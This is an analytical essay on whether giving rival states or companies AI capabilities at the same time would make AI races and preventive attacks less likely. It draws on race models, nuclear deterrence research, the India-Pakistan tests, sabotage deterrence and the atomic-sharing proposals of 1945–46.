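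*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance at a constant speed until they stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain, because a company that stopped would lose ground for a long time before its rival found out and stopped too.

They then let each company suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. When trust is low, both companies race. When trust is intermediate, somewhat faster news about the rival can make matters worse, because each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first, so neither stops. Much faster news solves the problem again, because a company that stops first then gives up very little.

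*Racing to Ruin* also shows how a tie can push companies further. In one example, a company's market share depends on how far ahead it is. With one set of the paper's numbers, a company whose rival never advanced from its starting point would stop at a capability of about 1.9. Two tied companies may go on to 3.5, where the rate of disaster is almost twice as high. If they split the market evenly regardless of who was ahead, there would be no reward for leading, and they would stop at about 1.0, which is safer.

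### Why a close race can be the most dangerous

The best-known model of AI races, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives a gloomier result for ties. It assumes that the first team to build a powerful AI wins and that each team can go faster by skimping on safety.

A simple example shows why a small gap in skill is dangerous in a race like this. Two teams compete, and the one with the higher score wins. A team's score is its skill minus its precautions, which range from 0 to 1. The winner's precautions equal the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Each team cares only about winning safely. If the leader has 0.3 more skill and takes precautions of 0.5, the follower can win by taking slightly less than 0.2. The leader therefore has to cut its own precautions to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A leader with 0.8 more skill could take precautions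 of 0.8 and still win, but two equally skilled teams would undercut each other until neither took any precautions.

Less hostile teams would take fewer risks. If each team valued a safe win by the other half as much as its own, a leader ahead by 0.3 could take precautions of 0.6. At an exact tie, precautions would still fall to zero, because even the smallest cut to them would decide the race.

*Racing to the Precipice* also found that more teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More information about rivals can increase it too. This result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because the two models let companies do different things with what they learn. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its precautions only once, so a team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety to give up, and nobody can punish it afterwards. Fudenberg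 and Koh's companies can see a rival speed up and respond, so each has something to lose by cheating. AI development seems closer to their model, at least until some company gains a lead too large for rivals to respond to.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply similar reasoning to states adopting a dangerous military technology. They call a race decisive when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close have more reason to compete. If China and the United States publicly received the same capability, they would know they were close, and by this logic would have more reason to cut corners on the next one.

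A related model suggests that the danger can come when the lagging state catches up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine when states use a new technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. We can't expect the same restraint from highly hostile rivals.

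*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence for the opposite view, that large gaps are the problem. Participants in a simplified AI race repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Closing the gap might therefore make the follower more cautious. But players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so if a leader shared its technology and then rushed ahead, its rival would probably show little caution. The game was designed to make unsafe choices faster, and its results are limited evidence of how a government or a company board would behave.

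### When states would agree to pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) include the gap between rivals in a model of two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state. Losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control of the AI means a loss of C for both states. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers.

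They conclude that fear of the rival dominates when the two states are nearly level. Their formulas give more mixed results. The table applies the formulas to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A gap of 0.2 means the frontrunner would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice.

| Cost of losing control (C) | No gap | Gap of 0.2 |
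|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2.5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |

For two level states, a mutual pause becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good (C of about 1.6). With the gap, C has to reach about 3.6, because the laggard will probably lose if both pause and so has more reason to gamble on racing. Closing the gap would therefore help in the middle row, where it gives the laggard a reason to join the pause. It would do harm in the bottom row, where the frontrunner is far enough ahead to pause whatever its rival does and the laggard is frightened enough to follow. If the two were level, a pause would again depend on each trusting the other.

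Reducing what the winner gains has no such drawback. If W fell from 1 to 0.5 with the gap still at 0.2, the laggard would accept a mutual pause once C reached about 1.3. An agreement to share the benefits of superintelligence might lower W without first closing the gap, if the laggard trusted the winner to keep its word.

### When companies choose a release date

Companies can develop AI at the same speed and still compete to release it first. Models of release dates address this narrower question. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two companies whose AI systems become better and safer the longer they work on them. The first to release gets 70% of the market and the second gets 30%. If they release together, each gets half.

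Qi calculates that a company without a rival would release an AI model at time 2.40, and that competition brings the release forward to 0.38, when the model has reached about a third of its possible quality. In the same calculation, the best release time for society, counting the harm that unfinished models do, is 2.64.

Qi says that both companies would release at that moment, but this does not follow from the payoffs. Releasing together at 0.38 would be worth about 0.15 to each, while a company that let its rival go first and waited until 2.40 would get about 0.21. More plausibly, one company releases much too early and the other waits. The model still shows how strongly the timing of the first release depends on the reward for being first. If the first company's share were 60% instead of 70%, the early release would move from 0.38 to about 0.72, and with an even split neither company would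 need to rush.

A rule that made companies release on the same date could produce an even split, but its details would matter. Qi finds that a mandatory waiting period backfires if companies must stop improving a model when they submit it for review, because they then race to submit unfinished models. A minimum quality standard works better because companies can't meet it by hurrying.

In this model, when only the slower company gives away its AI, the later advantage of being first shrinks. But the faster company expects this and releases even earlier, to make money while it can. Qi's example is Meta, which gave away its Llama models while trailing OpenAI and Google. The publication of Kimi K3's weights could put similar pressure on American companies today.

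### Closing the gap or removing the reward

Much of the disagreement over ties comes from whether a tied rival can pull ahead again. The teams in Armstrong's model and the states in Roussel's hurry because they can. In Gan's model, companies can't pull ahead because every later finding reaches all of them at once. Giving a rival a single AI model would still let either side pull ahead later, so Armstrong's and Roussel's pessimistic models describe it better. Gan's result would apply only to a standing rule that also covered every later advance.

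Few of these models include any transfer of capability. In Gan's model, companies publish their findings, and in Qi's, one company can give away its AI model. In Stafford and Trager's, a leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that gives up one kind of technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, this can prevent a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. The other models compare rivals that are already close with rivals that are far apart, and leave out how sharing might affect trust or how the recipient might use what it receives.

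| Model | Small gap | Large gap | Seeing the rival's progress | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Countries race if first place is worth enough more than second | Not included | Helps countries trust that both are keeping the baseline pace | One country's haste endangers both |
| Gan | Companies race, unless all publish everything at once | A one-year lead multiplies the odds against a rival by 2.5 | Publishing findings ends the race; auditing safety does not | Slowing down costs no customer income |
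| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Racing or pacing, depending on danger and expectations | The leader is less willing to wait for a tie | Helps at intermediate danger | Companies can change speed and respond |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Companies may go further before stopping | A company with a distant rival has less reason to go on | Usually helps, but can hurt when trust is intermediate | Stopping is permanent |
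| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams cut the most corners | The leader can afford to be careful | Can increase the danger | Each team chooses once and cannot respond |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | States compete harder | States compete less | Helps if it reveals a large gap | How far a small lead decides the race |
| Roussel and colleagues | A pause needs less fear but more trust | The frontrunner pauses readily, the laggard does not | Not included | How much the winner gains over the loser |
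| Qi | The first release comes much too early | The faster company releases first and the slower one waits | Makes promises to wait enforceable | The first to release gets a larger share |

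## Does parity make an attack less likely? The nuclear record

Most models of AI races leave out war, but a state that expects to lose could attack the leader's data centers instead of speeding up its own work. No country has fought a war over an AI lead, so the closest evidence comes from theories of why wars start and from the history of nuclear weapons.

### Two reasons to strike first

Imagine a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot out of fear that the other will, and knowing the other is afraid makes the fear worse. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two fully rational players could end up at war this way. He described a "multiplier" effect, in which a small initial chance of attack grows as each side takes the other's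 fear into account. Strategists call an attack preemptive if the attacker believes the other side is about to strike.

In a preventive attack, by contrast, the attacker expects its rival to be stronger later. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why the two sides may fail to reach a settlement, even though some settlement would leave both better off than war. The side that is gaining strength can promise to be generous, but it can't bind itself to keep the promise once it is stronger.

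Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power lead to both kinds of attack. If striking first brings an advantage, a state that waits gives its opponent the chance to take it. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that waiting is then much like suddenly losing power.

Powell (2004) stated in *The Inefficient Use of Power* that peace breaks down if the coming shift in power is larger than what fighting would destroy.

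Suppose two equally strong states, a leader and a follower in AI, are dividing something worth 100, with 10 available this year and 90 later. A war would destroy a tenth of whatever remains and give the winner the rest, so each state can expect 45 from fighting now (half of 90). Next year, the leader will have an AI system that raises its chance of winning a war to 80%. It could then expect 64.8 from fighting (80% of the 81 left after a war), so it would accept no less in a settlement. If the follower waits, it can get at most 35.2 (this year's 10 plus 25.2 later), so it does better by attacking now. Powell's condition holds because the leader's expected gain from fighting rises by 19.8, while war now would destroy only 10.

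The table compares this case with three others. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | State that might attack | What it expects from war now | Most it can expect from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader is about to pull ahead | Follower | 45 | 35.2 | Attack |
| Leader shares the system, so the two stay equal | Follower | 45 | 59.5 | No attack |
| Leader already has an 80% chance of winning, and the follower is about to draw level | Leader | 72 | 59.5 | Attack |
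| Leader is about to pull ahead, but war would destroy 60% of everything | Follower | 20 | 71.2 | No attack |

The second row gives the best theoretical argument that simultaneous release prevents attacks. The leader doesn't have to share everything, because the follower has no reason to attack as long as the leader's future chance of winning stays below about 68%.

The third row suggests that timing matters. Sharing a system before anyone has an advantage preserves the existing balance, but a follower that catches up later threatens a leader used to being ahead. A government that gives away its own technology has presumably accepted losing its lead, but a government may not have accepted that loss if a company publishes a model's weights without its approval.

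In the last row, fear of a ruinous war prevents the attack even without sharing. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so this row probably best describes an all-out war between them. Hacking a data center would destroy far less, so a much smaller shift in power might make it worthwhile.

### The case for equal arsenals

In 1982, the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker made an extreme case for parity when they argued for selective proliferation, which meant letting some additional countries have nuclear weapons. They reasoned that a country is most tempted to use the bomb against an enemy that can't retaliate, as the United States did in 1945, and that arming the weaker side of a dangerous rivalry would remove that temptation. They concluded that if every country had the bomb, the chance of a conflict between two countries turning nuclear would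 fall to zero.

That conclusion depends on the weapons surviving an attack. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) gives an example in which a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to threaten adequate retaliation, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one on the ground. A country with 200 missiles would have 100 left after an attack by 200. An attacker would need more than 2,400 missiles to leave a country that has 800 with fewer than 100.

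On these assumptions, two countries with 100 missiles each are unsafe despite being equal, because either could strike first and leave the other with about 50. Two countries with 800 each are safe, and a country with 800 would also be safe against a rival with 2,000. In the early 1980s, Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito similarly concluded from their models of missile stockpiles that an arms race can make war less likely if it gives both sides enough missiles to retaliate, and that disarmament can make war more likely.

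Kenneth Waltz, the best-known optimist about nuclear proliferation, argued in 1981 that even a small arsenal would deter attack if an enemy couldn't be sure of destroying it. But his views only partly support simultaneous release, because he thought the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than either no spread or rapid spread.

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the same view of small arsenals (2023). It also cites research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who collected data on nuclear states' threats and found that nuclear superiority had not consistently helped those states get their way. If AI is similar, a follower has less to fear from a rival's lead, and sharing would bring less benefit. But AI may be more useful than a nuclear weapon for coercion because a government can use it every day.

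### Why equality may not be enough

In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterrence does not follow automatically from both sides having nuclear weapons. Each side must also be able to protect its weapons, get them past the enemy's defenses and keep control of them during an attack. He was disagreeing with many prominent people of the time, who thought that nuclear weapons on both sides had made all-out war nearly impossible. Narang and Sagan, in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, apply Wohlstetter's warning to today's newer nuclear powers.

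Scott Sagan, who had earlier been Waltz's main opponent, replied that military organizations control nuclear weapons, and that their habits and interests may lead them to act in ways no sensible state would choose. Officers tend to see war as likely in the long run, which makes fighting early look attractive. Some senior American officers favored preventive war against the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, before it had many bombs. Sagan also worried about accidents, and that military organizations may neglect to protect their weapons.

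Sagan's first two points seem relevant to AI. An agreement could give two states the same model on the same day, but one might take months longer to secure its networks with it. During those months, it would be less secure than its rival.

A.F.K. Organski, who introduced power-transition theory in 1958, went further and argued that near-equality is dangerous. In his view, a dominant country can usually keep the peace because weaker countries know they would lose a war, but war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes about as powerful. Organski and Jacek Kugler later found that the major wars among the strongest powers occurred while one country was overtaking another, though about half of such overtakings did not lead to war.

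Powell's theory and Organski's disagree less than they seem to. Both suggest that changes in power are dangerous, and neither gives much reason to worry about two countries that have been equal for decades and expect to stay so. In Powell's theory, the declining side starts the war because it fears future weakness, while in Organski's the challenger usually does. Under either theory, simultaneous release is safer if it preserves an existing balance than if it suddenly raises a weaker, dissatisfied rival to the leader's level.

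### What the statistics can establish

Rauchhaus (2009) tested these ideas in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, using data in which each observation is one pair of countries in one year. The results roughly fit the case for parity. Disputes and wars were more likely when only one country in a pair had nuclear weapons than when neither did, but the odds of war fell sharply when both had them.

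In their reanalysis, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) found that two nuclear-armed countries were not significantly less likely to fight a war. Pairs in which only one country had nuclear weapons were more prone to low-level conflict, but not to war. Earlier work had implied that two nuclear-armed countries were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight.

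A number that large is a sign of a statistical problem. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, gives the counts from Rauchhaus's data:

| Pair of countries | Observations | Wars |
|---|---|---|
| Both have nuclear weapons | 805 | 0 |
| All other pairs | 454,814 | 62 |

Because the first row contains no wars, the ordinary method has no finite answer. Assuming a stronger preventive effect of nuclear weapons always fits the data better, so the estimate can grow without limit. Statisticians call this separation. Bell and Miller used a common remedy that, in the simplest case, amounts to adding half an observation to every cell of the table. Adding half a war to a group of only 805 observations has a big effect. Beiser-McGrath shows that it makes nuclear pairs look several times more likely to go to war than other pairs, though the data contain no wars between nuclear pairs. Other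 remedies avoid this reversal.

The choice of method matters so much because wars are so rare. The other pairs fought about once in 7,300 observations. At that rate, 805 observations would produce 0.11 wars on average, with a 90% chance of none, even if nuclear weapons made no difference.

That comparison somewhat understates the evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war, because most pairs of countries are far apart and have nothing to fight about, while nuclear pairs include rivals such as the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan. But even if such rivals fought 20 times as often as other pairs and nuclear weapons had no effect, there would still be an 11% chance of seeing no wars in 805 observations. The absence of war is encouraging, but the sample is too small to measure how much nuclear weapons reduce the risk.

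The count of zero also leaves out the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan, which a standard database of wars includes. Counting it gives nuclear pairs one war in 805 observations, about nine times the rate of the other pairs, so the result depends too heavily on a single conflict to settle the argument.

The evidence is somewhat better for pairs in which only one country has nuclear weapons, because there are more cases. An appendix called *Additional Cases* lists sixteen wars of this kind, including the Korean War and the Falklands War. Rauchhaus would expect this pattern. Bell and Miller attribute the extra low-level conflict to nuclear-armed states expanding their interests after they get the bomb. The weapon's effects are also hard to separate from the reasons for acquiring it, since countries with dangerous enemies are more likely to want one.

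Sanaei (2021) argues for looking beyond whether a state has nuclear weapons, because that measure treats a few poorly protected bombs like a fleet of missile submarines. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, instead looks at how stable the balance is between nuclear-armed states. In the paper's model, conventional war is much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. When neither side can gain from a nuclear first strike, both can take more risks with conventional weapons, which political scientists call the stability-instability paradox.

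In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly. They think earlier studies got mixed results partly because those studies overlooked indirect conflicts. If AI rivals behave similarly, parity could make a major war less likely but increase hacking and sabotage, which governments can carry out without openly fighting.

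### India and Pakistan, 1998 and 1999

The closest case to two rivals getting nuclear weapons at the same time came in May 1998, when India tested bombs on May 11 and 13 and Pakistan tested its own on May 28 and 30. Less than a year later, Pakistan sent soldiers across the line dividing the disputed region of Kashmir, and they occupied mountain positions near the Indian town of Kargil. India fought from May to July 1999 to drive them out.

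India kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the line, and neither country used nuclear weapons. An Indian government committee later judged that the tests had left room for a conflict below some threshold, and that Pakistan had exploited it. The case seems to fit the stability-instability paradox, since parity did not prevent the attack but may have kept the war small.

*India & Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) offers a different explanation. If each country had been certain that no conflict could turn nuclear, India could have used its larger army freely. On this view, Pakistan took the risk because instability at the nuclear level helped the weaker side. The possibility of escalation limited India's response and made other governments eager to intervene. Making the nuclear balance safer would encourage small attacks if the paradox is right but could discourage them if this explanation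 is right.

War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* disputes that the bomb caused the Kargil attack. Pakistani officers had proposed similar operations in the area before the nuclear tests. Still, according to the same article, Kargil is one of only two occasions when the forces of two nuclear-armed states have fought each other. The other was the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test.

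The longer record is also mixed. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* lists wars between India and Pakistan over Kashmir in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, then Kargil and further crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. It credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent a full-scale war since both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. But they had also avoided one for the 27 years before the tests. For much of that time, both could probably have built nuclear weapons, and each had reason to suspect the other could.

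India and Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests are an imperfect example of simultaneous release, because they revealed abilities that had developed over years and no agreement governed what either country would build next. But they do count against the idea that rivals become cautious as soon as both have the same powerful technology.

### Does equal AI let both sides retaliate?

Nuclear deterrence works because a country can still do terrible damage after an enemy has attacked it. Two states with equal AI don't automatically have that ability. Frontier AI needs large data centers, which stay in one place and are much easier to find than a submarine. A state could keep copies of a model's weights in a bunker, but if it lost its data centers, it would have few chips to run them on.

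Parity can even make a surprise attack more rewarding. If two states have the same model, either would gain a monopoly by destroying the other's data centers. Simultaneous release removes the follower's fear of falling behind, but not this incentive to attack. To deter such an attack, a state has to be able to retaliate by other means.

Cyberattacks are an unreliable way to retaliate. A state usually has to break into a network well before it needs to damage it, and it can lose that access if the owner fixes the flaw it used. In a crisis, a government might therefore feel pressure to attack before it loses access. Nuclear weapons are much more dependable for retaliation, but a threat to start a nuclear war over a damaged data center is hard to believe. The United States and China may therefore deter each other from all-out war while still being tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects.

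AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, for example by helping to locate missile launchers or submarines. In Schelling's example, two countries with 800 missiles each were safe. If both received AI that raised each missile's chance of destroying its target from 50% to 90%, an attack by 800 would leave only 80, fewer than the 100 needed to retaliate. The two countries would still be equal, but each would now have a reason to strike first.

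Whether sharing AI makes an attack less likely therefore depends at least as much on what the system does as on how many countries have it. AI that protects communications with submarines would strengthen both sides' ability to retaliate, while AI that finds submarines would threaten that ability. The same general-purpose model might help with either task.

### How likely is a preventive attack over AI?

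In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash examined three ways the race toward AGI could lead to a preventive war. They concluded that the probability was low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one.

The bargaining example suggests a possible reason. A state trying to stop a rival from building AGI may have to fight an equal, whereas one that already has AGI might expect to win quickly and with few losses, at least before its rival catches up. If this is right, simultaneous release could help by preventing a monopoly. The worst arrangement might be to let one side have a monopoly for a year or two and then allow its rival to catch up.

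Leaders have no reason to start a war over AGI if they think it will be another useful technology, but they might accept heavy losses if they expect it to bring permanent domination. Clark (2025), discussing RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* in *Import AI 430*, calls this a trap for people who work on AI policy, because telling governments how powerful AI could become may be necessary for good decisions but may also make an attack more likely. RAND's low estimate could therefore become outdated if leaders start to believe the most dramatic forecasts, even if the technology has not changed.

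The history of attacks on nuclear programs is less reassuring than the low estimate. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking these programs. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

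None of those three targets had nuclear weapons. China's early nuclear program may be a closer comparison to the AI race, because an attacker would have had to fight a large and hostile country. According to the political science site Good Authority, the United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking the program because they regarded Mao Zedong as aggressive and dangerous. Neither attacked, and China's foreign policy arguably became less disruptive after it had the bomb. A preventive attack on China or the United States today would be even riskier.

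### Deterring a lead by threatening sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, think rivals can prevent domination without sharing anything. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, the others would sabotage its project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack power plants or data centers. Each state would know this in advance, so none would make the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and think the major powers are already in roughly this position.

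MAIM and simultaneous release would both make it harder for one state to get far ahead, but simultaneous release would raise the follower to the leader's level, while MAIM would hold the leader back. MAIM could therefore slow AI development without giving more people access to dangerous models. It would also require much less trust, since neither state has to give its rival anything.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) explain in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that MAIM takes its name and logic from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss, whereas under MAIM it has to attack first, because of research that might lead to a decisive advantage. Since MAIM threatens a preventive attack, the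 result if deterrence fails is the kind of war that parity is supposed to prevent.

It's also hard to say when a state should carry out the threat, because no obvious line separates improving an ordinary model from making a bid for domination. A state that waits for clear proof may act too late, and one that acts on early signs may attack a harmless project. Supporters can answer that a state could start with minor sabotage. That would help only if the target took this as a warning and did not assume that a larger attack was coming.

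Barnett and Scher, who also have doubts about a US national project, worry about this approach. They say security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing models but weak enough for rival states to watch progress and interfere. That range is narrow, and a company that improved its security for good reasons might exceed it. AI projects are visible and vulnerable today because they rely on many thousands of advanced chips, but more efficient algorithms could change that. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under mutual threats of sabotage as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium.

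Sharing information about progress could make MAIM safer, because a state that knows what its rival is building has less reason to attack based on a guess. But it would also show a saboteur what to target. Sharing the AI itself would do more to remove the motive for sabotage, but only if the follower expected to receive later systems too. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes a great power that believes its rival is close to superintelligence and fears economic, technological and military subjugation. Access to last year's model would do little to ease those fears.

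In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict it. In the earlier example, the follower had no reason to attack as long as the leader's future chance of winning stayed below about 68%. Good defenses might keep it below that level even if the leader shared nothing. But they would take time to build, and a rival might mistake some of them for preparations to attack.

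## Would a rival believe the offer, and could it be carried out?

Sharing a capability can calm a rival only if the rival believes the offer and the leader can deliver on it. American presidents and their advisers have several times considered sharing or giving up a military technology in which the United States led, starting with the atomic bomb.

### The offers of 1945 and 1946

In July 1945, Stimson, the US secretary of war, advised President Truman to disclose little about the atomic bomb until the Soviet Union gave its citizens more freedom. By September he had changed his mind. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) argued that demanding internal change would make agreement less likely because Soviet leaders would resent it. He expected them to have a bomb within four to 20 years whatever the United States did, and he thought the important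 question was whether they would then be willing partners.

Stimson proposed approaching Moscow directly after talks with Britain. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union promised not to make any. It would lock away its existing bombs if all three agreed not to use one without the others' consent. They might also share the civilian benefits of atomic energy. Stimson admitted that this could bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner, but believed that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him."

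Stimson did not offer to explain how to build a bomb. Patterson stressed this in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* because others in the government had missed it. At a cabinet meeting on September 21, Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson asked whether the United States would be giving everything and receiving nothing, and Truman had to explain that he was thinking of exchanging scientific knowledge, not industrial methods. According to the notes in *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), six of those present simply agreed with Stimson, three opposed him and three wanted more time.

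Truman never made the direct approach, so nobody can say whether Stimson's plan would have worked. In November, the United States, Britain and Canada called instead for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Stimson had warned against this route because he thought the Soviet government would not take a proposal from a large group of countries seriously.

A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, then designed a system of control for a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own every dangerous atomic plant in the world. The United States would disclose its knowledge in steps. In its covering letter in *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the committee expected at least four steps, starting with the disclosure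 of what other countries needed to judge the proposal.

The consultants thought that theoretical knowledge might shorten a rival's work by a year or so, or perhaps not significantly. American plants would stay on American soil during the transition, so the United States would still be ahead if the plan broke down. *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972), explains that the consultants had not wanted to discuss the stages of the transition because doing so implied distrust of the Soviet Union, but Acheson's committee insisted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them."

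The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN commission on June 14, 1946. He kept most of the consultants' design but added penalties. The consultants had deliberately left enforcement out, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) called for penalties that no country could veto in the UN Security Council. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Gromyko, responded with the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), which reversed the order of steps and kept the veto.

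| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Countries set up the authority, with inspections and punishments, and get it working | Countries ban atomic weapons by treaty and destroy existing ones within three months |
| Later step | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stockpile and hands over its know-how | Countries set up a system of control |
| If the other side stops halfway | The Soviet Union has opened its territory to inspectors, and the United States still has its bombs | The United States has no bombs, and nobody is inspecting the Soviet Union |

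Each government proposed the order of steps that was safer for itself. Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. Soviet diplomats asked how they could know that the Americans would ever destroy their bombs. Wu reports that the Americans only ever promised to do so once safeguards provided security for everyone. The Soviets acknowledged that a ban could not guarantee a later agreement on control. In 1947, the negotiators could not agree on what "destruction" meant. The Soviet draft covered the bombs but not control of the nuclear fuel inside them, which the Americans considered the real danger.

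The commission approved a report based largely on the American plan in December 1946, with ten countries in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

A better order of steps might not have saved them. The historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that in August 1945, before Stimson wrote his memorandum, Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. If Gromyko was right, neither leader expected the other to carry out the most important steps.

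Baruch also pointed out that, even with a good agreement, sharing would leave much less time to react if the agreement collapsed. He thought another country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch. But once the basic information was widely known and the authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized a plant could have a bomb within 12 months.

### The secret leaks anyway

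The Soviet Union had already obtained much of the technology from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, separately described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in 1944 and 1945. Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly, a motive close to the modern argument for simultaneous release.

The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American design. Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. It could not save more because the country was also short of uranium. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the project, suspected that the stolen documents were disinformation, so Soviet scientists had to check them. Two of the spies, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, described the same device without knowing about each other, which made their reports more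 credible.

The period after the first Soviet atomic test does not look stable. In January 1950, five months after the test, Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. In June, North Korea invaded South Korea with Stalin's approval. John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, historians of Soviet espionage, think Stalin might have refused if the American nuclear monopoly had lasted longer. Hall's defenders reply that without a Soviet bomb, the United States might have used nuclear weapons again. Both claims are hard to test, and Stalin had other reasons for approving the invasion, including the Communist victory in China.

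Sharing by theft also lacks much of what is supposed to make sharing stabilizing. The American government did not know how much the Soviet Union had stolen, so the Soviet nuclear test came as a shock. The Soviet government had promised nothing in return. And the two countries had equal knowledge but not equal arsenals. At the end of 1950, the United States had about 300 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had about five.

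### Reagan's offer to share missile defense

In 1983, President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that a country with such defenses could strike first and then stop the weakened retaliation. When Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986, he offered to immediately sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defense while both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles.

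According to the American notes in *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Gorbachev said he could not take Reagan seriously on sharing when the United States would not supply the Soviet Union with oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories. If it gave away high technology, he said, that would be "a second American Revolution." Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought the benefits would not be shared. Gorbachev said he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

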